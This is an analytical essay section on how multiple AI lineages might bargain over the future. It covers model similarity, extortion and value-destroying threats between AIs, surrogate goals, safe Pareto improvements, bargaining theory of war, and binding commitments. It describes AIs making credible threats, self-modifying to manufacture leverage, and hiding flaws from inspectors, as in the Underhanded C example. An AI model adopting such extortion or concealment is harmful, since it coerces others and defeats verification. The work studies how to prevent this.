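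Models from the same company can differ. Five Claude models disagreed strongly with one another on more than 20,000 of these requests, although the requests were deliberately hard and don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests how models generalise from people's values, models from the same developer agreed on 76.8% of questions and models from different developers on 72.2%. Knowing who made a model therefore helps only a little in predicting its choices.

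Other measurements point to a shared outlook with some differences. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), all eight models ranked universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and security among their top three values, but they split evenly over which came first. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked independence second and power fifth out of ten; no other model ranked power as high. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that act as agents. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another on moral verdicts 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for human annotators, a much smaller gap than the one Huang and colleagues found.

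Models may also be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that 18 models picked out of web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On its scale of agreement, two readers scored 0.040, two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178. Picking passages is very different from choosing what to do with a galaxy, as is nearly everything else these studies measure. The studies also test only assistants that companies trained for similar customers, and systems that controlled their own resources might differ from one another more or less than these assistants do.

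### Five or ten lineages

A statistical formula can turn similarity into an effective number of parties. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth this many independent ones:

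k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the effective number is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. For human annotators, the effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the task.

Nobody has measured the correlation that matters here, which is how much more likely one lineage is to have the right values if another one does. If it were also 0.39, ten lineages would count as about 2.2. The table puts these numbers into the bodhisattva formula, assuming that rivals are as common as bodhisattvas and that there are no destroyers:

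| Chance that a lineage has the right values | Five independent lineages | Ten independent lineages | Ten that count as 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 45% | 19% |
| 1 in 4 | 48% | 50% | 39% |

If each lineage has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the right values, ten lineages are far too few, and it hardly matters whether they are independent. If the chance is 1 in 10, even five independent lineages do well, and the main worry is that the lineages will be too similar.

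The last column may be too pessimistic. Kohli's formula measures how much information a panel's combined votes contain, whereas a hedge needs only one lineage to be right. Suppose there is a 39% chance that shared training gives all ten lineages the same values, and that otherwise each gets its values independently. The correlation is again 0.39, but if the right values are rare, the ten lineages hedge about as well as 6.5 independent ones would (0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 10).

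The human estimates of p don't carry over to AI either. Few people are willing to devote most of their resources to doing good, but a developer could try to train that commitment into a lineage. The right values could then be far more common among AI lineages than among people. But if every developer used the same flawed method, all the lineages could end up with the wrong values. Easygoers may also be missing if most AI lineages have linear returns.

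One advantage of similarity is that lineages with similar training are more likely to value the same moral public good. Ten lineages with equal resources can fund such a good only if each values it at least a tenth as much as its own favourite project. A lineage that held half of all resources would refuse a deal in which everyone contributed everything unless it valued the good at least half as much as its own project, because it would be supplying half the resources. The others might have to let it contribute less.

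Ten lineages could also represent many more than ten value systems if each let its users decide how to spend its share. The bargain would then, in effect, be among the users, and the range of 10,000 to a million powerholders would apply to them much more directly.

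## Threats that destroy value

In the bargains described so far, a lineage that couldn't get a deal either kept its own resources or fought for more. It could also make a value-destroying threat by committing to produce something another party considers bad unless that party makes concessions. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay on compromise, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value at all.

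Threats exploit the same differences in values that make moral trade possible. Footnotes in Forethought's *Better Futures* series point out that Alice could threaten to withhold something Bob likes, as well as threaten to cause a specific harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to withhold, because causing a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with money. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob is better off paying if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it if he refuses. Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button, so committing to the threat is worthwhile for her if she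 thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he will pay.

Her difficulty is getting Bob to believe her. Ellsberg observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it, so it looks irrational once the victim has refused. AI lineages may find it easier than people do to make their threats credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies conflict between AI systems, and *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that an AI could hand a decision to a subagent bound by instructions that others can inspect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments, a natural remedy for distrust, could also make extortion easier.

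### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. A hard bargain is different. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes two people trading water and food, who will both die if they can't agree. If the one with water demands nearly all the food, the terms are harsh, but the other person would have died of thirst if the two had never met.

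Taken literally, this test rules out too many deals when the parties compete for resources. In the earlier deal over staples with paperclips inside, the paperclip faction ended up with the equivalent of 90 units, but it would have had all 120 if the staple faction had never existed. It lost those 30 units because it had a rival, not because of the deal. A better test is to ask what would have happened if the rival had kept its share and never dealt with anyone. The paperclip faction would then have had 80 units, less than it got from the deal, so the deal was only a hard bargain.

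The lineage that runs painful experiments is a borderline case. Suppose it runs 100 experiments for its own research and asks another lineage to pay it to stop. The second lineage would prefer that the experimenters had never existed. But the first lineage would run the experiments even if nobody could pay to stop them, so the payment reduces suffering. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that the law should treat a threat of lawful action as coercive only if the action wouldn't have occurred if no threat had been possible. By that standard, asking for payment to stop the 100 experiments is a hard bargain. If the lineage plans another 100 only because it expects someone to pay, the demand for those is extortion. An outsider would see 200 identical experiments and couldn't tell which were which without knowing why each was planned, as with the neighbour's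 second storey.

### What threats cost

If Alice presses the button, $10,500 disappears and nobody gains anything. If Bob pays, the total stays the same, but $1,000 moves from his projects to hers. That matters morally if his projects were the valuable ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others. They could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats, even if nobody carried one out. For example, a lineage that gave up 10% of its remaining resources to each of ten threats would have about 35% left. Caring about more things also gives others more to threaten. A lineage that wants to prevent suffering everywhere is more exposed than one that cares only about its own galaxies, because anyone who can cause suffering can threaten it.

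When lineages do carry out threats, the damage can be far greater than the resources involved. Suppose executed threats use 1% of all resources, the other 99% go to the best possible use, and a unit of bads outweighs a unit of goods by 100 to 1. If the best possible future is worth 1, the total is:

0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The future is then slightly worse than nothing. If bads and goods counted equally, the total would be 0.98. In general, if bads count w times as much as goods, threats wipe out all the value once they use a fraction 1/(1 + w) of resources. That fraction is 50% when w is 1, about 9% when w is 10, and just under 1% when w is 100.

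Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some bads might take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them. A ratio of 100 to 1 therefore needn't come from a gloomy moral view.

### Which moral views are most exposed

The damage also depends on whether value has an upper limit and how goods and bads combine. On a bounded view, extra goods bring the future's value closer to a ceiling. Suppose a future contains 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads. A view that adds them jointly subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit, so this future is as good as one with 9 units of goods and no bads. A view that adds them separately applies a limit to each total before combining them. The tenth unit of goods may then add almost nothing, while the first unit of bads still counts heavily.

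If a view totals goods and bads separately and then adds the two totals, a tiny amount of bad can cancel much of the good. Forethought imagines a civilisation that fills 10²² stars, all but one of them with good things. Suppose a flourishing society around one star is enough to get halfway to the view's upper limit on value, and the view treats goods and bads symmetrically. The one bad star then gets halfway to the lower limit, so the whole future achieves at most half of its possible value.

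Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade would lead to a "mostly-great" future, which achieves at least half of the possible value. Their answers for each type of view are as follows, assuming in the middle column that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources:

| If the correct view has | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, joint addition, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
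| A ceiling, joint addition, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| A ceiling, separate addition, and a floor at least as far from zero | Unlikely, with a value of zero at best | More hopeful |
| A ceiling, separate addition, and no floor or a far deeper one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | More hopeful |
| No ceiling, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless views are resource-compatible | Unlikely unless views are resource-compatible |
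| No ceiling, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless views are resource-compatible |

Preventing threats doesn't help much on views that put no upper limit on value, because lineages with linear values have little to gain from trade anyway. For the other views, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could succeed once threats are gone. That seems too hopeful for views that add up goods and bads separately. One star system full of suffering does the same damage whatever its cause, and a lineage that didn't care about suffering could create one without threatening anyone.

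Only the view in the first row handles threats well, and *Better Futures* argues that views with joint addition have strange implications. On these views, a future in which millions of galaxies of goods exactly cancel out a million galaxies of bads is no better than extinction, but adding one pleasant civilisation around a single star could make it mostly great.

These conclusions are tentative. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little public writing on threats exists because discussing them can make them more likely. In his summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says the prospect of trade helps lift the expected value of the future comfortably above 1% of the best possible. But he sets aside the risk of vast suffering, an omission he calls "a big caveat".

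### Refusing to give in

If Alice knew that Bob would never pay, threatening him could only cost her money. A lineage could try to get this protection by publicly and permanently committing to refuse every threat.

The policy works only if threateners learn of it before they commit themselves. Suppose Alice builds a machine that will press the button unless she gets paid, before she knows whether Bob would pay. If she thinks 40% of people would pay, she expects to gain 0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $500 = $100. If Bob is among the other 60%, he loses everything. In an online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, one participant raises this objection to the claim that nobody would rationally threaten an agent that never gives in.

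Tobias Baumann, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, adds that threateners might punish a lineage for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. The lineage also has to recognise threats correctly. If it mistakes hard bargains for extortion, it will turn down deals that would have helped it. And if two lineages each decide that the other's demand is extortion, neither will back down.

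### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Baumann first published it in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears being killed and deliberately acquires an equally strong aversion to something meaningless, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If the threat fails and the extortionist carries it out, nobody dies.

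A lineage that hates suffering could give its successors a surrogate goal of preventing others from burning their own resources. If all the threats in the earlier 1% example had targeted this goal, they would have wasted 1% of resources and caused no suffering, for a total of 0.99 instead of −0.01. But the lineage would still lose whatever it handed to extortionists, because it would give in as often as before.

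A surrogate goal works only if threateners believe that the lineage really cares about it and find threats against it about as attractive as the original ones. If the new threats are less attractive, threateners will keep using the original ones, and if they are more attractive, threateners will make more threats. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* why both conditions are hard to meet. Observers learn what an agent values mainly by watching what it does, but an agent that spent much effort on its surrogate goal would be neglecting its real goals. Threateners may also know things the lineage doesn't about what each threat would take to carry out, and these could make them prefer the original threat. The lineage could compensate by making surrogate threats slightly more profitable, but this would weaken its bargaining position.

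Surrogate goals are harder to use when there are many lineages. If two lineages abhor suffering but have different surrogate goals, a threat to cause suffering puts pressure on both, while a threat against one surrogate goal puts pressure on only one, so an extortionist might prefer to threaten suffering. A lineage would also have a reason to drop its surrogate goal later, since having the goal invites threats against it. Baumann thinks the lineage could solve this second problem by committing not to change its goals again.

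In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking the user's business, or to burn $100. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

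Telling models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training them on examples worked best, and a three-step method came close. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat and, if so, rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. It then sees only the rewritten version when it decides how to respond, so it can't dismiss the threat as harmless. This method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

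These results are promising, but the task was narrow. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could only give in or refuse. The experiments also didn't include an opponent choosing which threat to make, so they don't show that extortionists would switch to the harmless threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties bargain so that none of them is worse off, and at least one is better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The parties therefore don't need to agree on who would have won.

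Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken. In a version for lineages, two of them want the same region of space, and each can insist on having it or yield. They agree in advance to replace the original results with new ones. The first lineage's score comes first in each pair:

| Choices | Original scores | New scores |
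|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First insists, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare exactly as they did before, and the lineages should choose as they would have anyway. If they had made only the clash less harmful, both would have had more reason to insist.

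The extra value in this example comes from another option open to the second lineage. That option is worth 8 to the first lineage and nothing to the second, so the second would never choose it on its own. When the first insists and the second yields, the second uses this option and the first gives it 3 in return, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. When both insist, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash and a 7 in 12 chance that both yield.

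Without that extra option, no such improvement would be possible here. The scores of 5 and 1 already add up to the most the two could share, so the formula would have to leave both unchanged. A straight-line formula that leaves two different scores unchanged leaves every score unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players made improvements much more common in randomly generated games. Contracts with an outside party would make improvements possible in almost any game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed. But if the lineages already control everything, there may be no outside party to contract with.

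*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a renegotiation clause. Each lineage bargains as it normally would, but if their demands clash and both have the clause, they switch to a result that is better for both. According to a summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, lineages that can see enough of each other's decision procedures would plausibly have their own reasons to adopt such strategies. If all of them do, each gets at least as much as it would from the possible deal it likes least. For example, if the possible deals ranged from a 40–60 split to a 60–40 split, each lineage could count on at least the value of 40.

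These methods assume that the parties can make binding commitments and will treat the new game like the old one. They also preserve each side's bargaining power, which helps make them acceptable to strong lineages but leaves weak ones as easy to extort as before. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the CLR agenda, warns that AIs or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone proposes one.

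### A general ban

The most direct remedy would be for the lineages to outlaw value-destroying threats and have a referee punish anyone who makes one. Unlike surrogate goals, an effective ban would also stop extortionists from collecting payments. The ban would work only if the referee could detect threats and were strong enough to deter them.

Existing law shows how hard it is to write a rule against threats. Berman (2010) explains in *Blackmail* that you are ordinarily allowed to threaten anything you are allowed to do. Blackmail is the puzzling exception, since it may be legal to reveal an embarrassing secret but is a crime to demand money for keeping it. Forethought gives a contrasting example in which Bob can lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Lineages with different values may not even agree on which acts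 are harmful, so a ban might need a judge.

Elhauge's test avoids ranking values, but a lineage could get around it. Forethought points out that groups might modify themselves to produce things that others regard as bad. Suppose a lineage trained its successors to want painful experiments for their own sake, so that others would pay to stop them. The experiments would pass Elhauge's test because the successors would run them even if nobody could pay. The referee would have to investigate where the desire came from.

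Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that all parties would accept a reliable ban, or that it would last. A lineage that expects to gain from threats has a reason to vote against the ban. The others could offer it resources to agree, though that would be much like giving in to extortion before any threat is made.

### A single winner

A lineage that controlled everything would face no threats from rivals, but it might have the wrong values. In the earlier example of ten lineages, a random winner and an even split each had an expected value of 0.1, where the best possible future is worth 1. But if bad things count 100 times as much as good things and executed threats use just 0.1% of all resources, the split is worth about zero.

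A better compromise can withstand more executed threats. If it would otherwise achieve 80% of the possible value, whichever view is right, it still does better than a random winner as long as executed threats use less than about 0.7% of resources. If bads counted no more than goods, that limit would be about 39%.

But a winner with the wrong values could also produce terrible things without threatening anyone. If each of the nine wrong lineages would use 1% of the universe for suffering digital workers, a random winner would have an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = −0.8. A divided future could contain such workers too, but a lineage that cared about them could offer resources in exchange for better treatment.

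## Making bargains and keeping them

Wars destroy things that both sides want, yet states keep fighting them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as a puzzle, because two sides that know a fight will be destructive should be able to agree on a settlement that reflects its likely result and avoid the losses. In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

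The same holds when one side is stronger. Suppose A would win with probability p, and a fight would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between:

p − c_A and p + c_B

The more resources fighting would waste, the wider this range becomes, and some deals remain possible as long as fighting wastes anything. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling, so it doesn't cover lineages with increasing returns.

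Fearon concludes that rational states miss such deals mainly because they hide information from each other or can't trust each other to keep their promises. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing. AI lineages could run into all three problems, though not necessarily as often as states do.

### Hidden information

If each player in the $100 example is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both. With these costs, no deal is possible once the players' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140% or more.

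Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each can gain by lying. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise but had no good way to correct this view. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

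A side can also hide how much it minds fighting. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for part of the $100. The odds are still even and a fight still costs A $20, but B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and only B knows it. If A demands $50, B accepts. If A demands $60, B can keep $40 by accepting, so it fights only if its cost is below $10, which has a 25% chance of being true. Demanding $60 therefore earns A an average of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = $52.50. No other demand has a higher average, so a rational A demands $60 and accepts a 25% risk of a fight.

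B can't remove the risk by announcing how much fighting would hurt it, because it would claim the harm would be small whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random.

Advanced AIs may be able to reveal only what a bargain requires. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them more vulnerable to one. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this problem, although it would be only as trustworthy as the data it uses. Assadi adds that artificial minds may be easier to read than human ones, which would help a lineage show how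 far it was prepared to go. But technology could also make deception more effective, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident which effect will be stronger.

### Promises that one side would break

Two sides can agree completely about the odds and still fight. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of later punishment often encourages cooperation, but it doesn't help here because the victim would be dead.

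A large first-strike advantage creates the same problem. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $45, so only splits that give each side at least $45 are safe. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either side, so keeping both peaceful would take $110, more than the $100 available. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that would last.

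A shift of power after the deal may be the most serious problem for lineages. Suppose two lineages share resources that produce 100 units a year. Each values a unit 10% less for every year it has to wait, so all present and future units together are worth 1,000 today. If the lineages fought a war for everything now, each would have an even chance of winning. From next year, one of them will have an 80% chance. For the declining lineage, the damage from a war would be equivalent to losing 100 units.

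If the declining lineage fights now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400. If it waits, the rising lineage can offer it at most 100 units this year. From next year, the rising lineage will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which is 90 units a year. The remaining 10 units a year are worth 90 today, so waiting is worth at most 190 and the declining lineage should attack.

Both would do better with a permanent even split, which is worth 500 to each. But once the rising lineage can take 90 units a year, it has no reason to settle for 50, and both of them know this in advance. Fearon's general condition for a preventive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later, is:

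δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is what a unit received next year is worth today. The declining side's cost of war, c_B, is measured in years of total output, so it is 1 in this example. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the right-hand side is only 0.01. If the rising side's chances rose only to 55%, the left-hand side would be slightly below zero and peace would hold.

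The declining lineage fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear an attack. German leaders worried similarly about Russia's growing strength in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making.

A deal can itself change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns didn't trust him not to use the islands to demand more. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would win a war 60% of the time. If the first country gets 60% of the disputed resources, it may use them to become stronger and make new demands. Dividing star systems would raise the same worry,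 since a lineage could use their energy and materials to build weapons as well as whatever it values.

A rising side can sometimes prevent a war by giving up part of its new strength. States in nineteenth-century Europe sometimes did this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. Handing over territory in small pieces can also help. According to Fearon, disputes over strategic territory lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning.

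### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon points out that rivals can usually find a compromise, even over something they can't easily divide, such as the throne of Spain, where a dispute over which prince would become king led to the Franco-Prussian War. One side can pay the other, they can link the dispute to another issue, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts.

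Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. Drawing lots, for example, works only if both sides can bind themselves to the result.

Lineages would have plenty of galaxies to divide and many ways to compensate one another. But the problem would remain for rivals that care only about being ahead.

### Could AIs bind themselves?

Many people expect advanced AIs to be much better than states at making deals. AIs could work through complicated offers quickly and would be less likely to misjudge what would happen if talks failed. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if leaders had understood that they were starting a total war. AIs might also be able to rewrite themselves so that they had to keep a promise, then show one another their code as proof.

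If that worked, it would solve the problem of shifting power. The rising lineage could build into itself and all its successors a permanent commitment to the even split, so its rival would have no reason to attack. The commitment would have to be visible to the rival, impossible to remove and free of loopholes.

Assadi doubts that code would provide this assurance. If future AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may be no more transparent to themselves, or easier to modify at will, than human brains are. You can't tell from reading a neural network's billions of numbers whether it will break a treaty when it has the chance. AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, but a lineage would then have to prove that the version it let others inspect was the one in control.

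Even ordinary code can mislead an inspector. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly does something else. The 2015 task, based on nuclear disarmament, was to write a program that compares a measurement of an object with a reference measurement and reports whether the object is a real warhead. The winning entry could be made to approve objects with very little nuclear material, so a country could have got credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. Assadi uses this case to question "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. Each builder would have a reason to hide a flaw in the machine, and would have to worry that the other had hidden one.

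Lineages could also use escrow, as Victoria and Paul could for their much smaller deal. Assadi cites a proposal to secure environmental treaties this way and suggests that the same method could support peace treaties. If a lineage could gain 15 units by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, its deposit would have to be worth more than 30 units to deter it. If the lineage grew and could gain 60 units, the deposit would have to exceed 120. The escrow holder would also have to stay strong enough to stop the lineage from seizing its deposit back. The holder would be a referee rather than a judge, since it would need to know only whether a lineage had kept its word.

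Advanced AI would probably make indivisible prizes less of a problem, and could do the same for hidden information if ways of proving claims improve faster than ways of faking them. Commitment problems could shrink or grow: better contracts would help, but a technology that lets one side pull ahead quickly makes waiting more dangerous for the other. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war during the race to develop advanced AI.

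### Dividing space before expansion

Lineages could avoid many later negotiations by agreeing on how to divide the universe before any of them spreads into space. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues that this would be the easiest time to do so, because distance makes later bargaining extremely slow.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. If its most distant galaxies sent digital representatives to a congress at the centre, the trip would take 55 million years, and news of the decisions would take another 55 million to come back. A trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds, and perhaps fewer because space is expanding. Minds that ran much faster than human ones would find the wait even longer. The Milky Way is only about 100,000 light-years across, so a congress there could meet roughly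 a thousand times as often.

Messages between galaxies would probably also have to pass through a chain of relay stations. Tomasik cites an estimate that a 22-terawatt transmission could be detected 720 light-years away. Reaching ten times as far takes a hundred times as much power.

In the early deal, the lineages could either divide regions among themselves or agree on one package of goals and designs and send it everywhere. Separate regions suit lineages that want different places, like the majority and the utilitarians in the Milky Way deal. But a lineage could cheat by settling more than its share, and the others might not find out for millions of years. Tomasik favours the shared package on this point, because no lineage gains from settling extra territory if every probe carries the same compromise.

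The shared package has its own drawbacks. If every region has to serve all the lineages, they lose the gains from giving each one the places it values most. They also have to agree in detail on how to use the resources, whereas lineages with separate regions can each make their own plans.

A clear boundary doesn't solve the problem of shifting power either. Two lineages might start with equal regions, but one might find a much better way to use its stars and become strong enough to demand more. Dividing space early helps most if the lineages are soon too far apart to attack each other.

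### Mixing factions in every region

Lineages with separate regions would have trouble checking on one another. Tomasik considers sending inspectors to distant galaxies, but a galaxy that was breaking the rules could destroy the inspectors. The galaxy might have to prove at the next congress that it hadn't interfered with them, and he isn't sure it could.

He thinks it might work better if every faction were present in every galaxy, in proportion to its share of the whole. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists could then watch each other closely and make most of their deals locally, without waiting for messages from elsewhere.

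People sometimes enforce agreements without an outside authority. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day. The fishers policed the system themselves. They had good reason to watch for cheats, since anyone who took the wrong spot was taking it from another fisher.

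But the fishers could all see the same stretch of water, and none could wipe out the rest. In a mixed galaxy, one faction might destroy the others. Distant galaxies might be unable to confirm what had happened, and Tomasik asks whether a police force could put it right even if they could. Living close together could also make a surprise attack easier. Mixing therefore works best if defenders have the advantage at short range, or if each faction could retaliate after an attack.

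Mixing also reduces the gains from trade. If the utilitarians had to keep a tenth of the Milky Way to watch the majority, the majority would lose a tenth of the one galaxy it cared about. A small monitoring station would take up much less space, but it would be easier to destroy.

### Building one joint successor

Lineages might merge to avoid having to police a deal. They would build a single AI to act for all of them, give it their resources and stop existing as separate powers. No lineage would then be left to break the agreement, but they would all have to trust the new AI.

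Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that the obvious design, which maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities, is a mistake if the parties have different beliefs about the world. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and studied the behaviour of a simple agent they built. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another.

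In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan because each thinks they will probably get the whole cake.

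A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan. With equal weights, it always cuts the cake in half, since 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 is more than the 15 it would get by giving the whole cake to one person. To follow the better plan, it has to change the weights after looking at the cake. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had given to what the robot saw:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to the observation

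If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the weight, so she gets the whole cake. By the theorem, every Pareto-optimal joint agent must behave as if it followed this rule at each step. It must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that party. If the parties agree about the world, the weights never change and the fixed sum works.

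Critch interprets this as settling bets. For example, two lineages that disagree about how many distant galaxies aliens have already colonized could agree that whichever is right will get more say over the joint agent. Both would welcome the deal beforehand, but the loser would regret it later and might try to pull out if it still had any power of its own.

Small differences in forecasting can add up to a large shift in power. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives a recurring event a 60% chance while the other gives it 50%. If the event happens 60% of the time, the better forecaster will hold about 88% of the weight after 100 trials and more than 99.99% after 500.

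That is a strange result for anyone who wants to preserve a range of values. One value system has almost disappeared because its supporters were worse at predicting events, even though no one judged the values themselves. A lineage that was wrong about aliens might still be right about what matters. Critch notes that the joint agent behaves as if it were learning which party's values are correct, although its observations show only whose beliefs about the world were more accurate. Lineages could reserve a minimum share for each party, but if they still disagreed about the world, this would rule out some bets that both wanted to make.

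The result also gives the lineages little guidance on which deal to choose. A machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too, so they would still need a bargaining rule and a way to ensure that each did better than its disagreement point. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned all they can from them. In practice, a party might misreport its beliefs or exaggerate how well it could do alone to get more weight. If fully rational lineages shared all their information, as Fearon's argument about war suggests they might, they would have few disagreements left to bet on.

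Two lineages that can't trust each other to keep a treaty may also struggle to build a machine together. Each would worry about hidden code, as in the disarmament contest.

### Successors that change their minds

Any of these arrangements might have to last for billions of years. Tomasik doubts complex minds that keep learning would preserve their goals for that long. He thinks galaxies that lost touch would probably develop different beliefs and values, which could eventually lead to conflict.

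Even lineages that start out close together could end up far apart. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after walking 10 metres in any direction, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Minds that could redesign themselves would have many more directions to go in.

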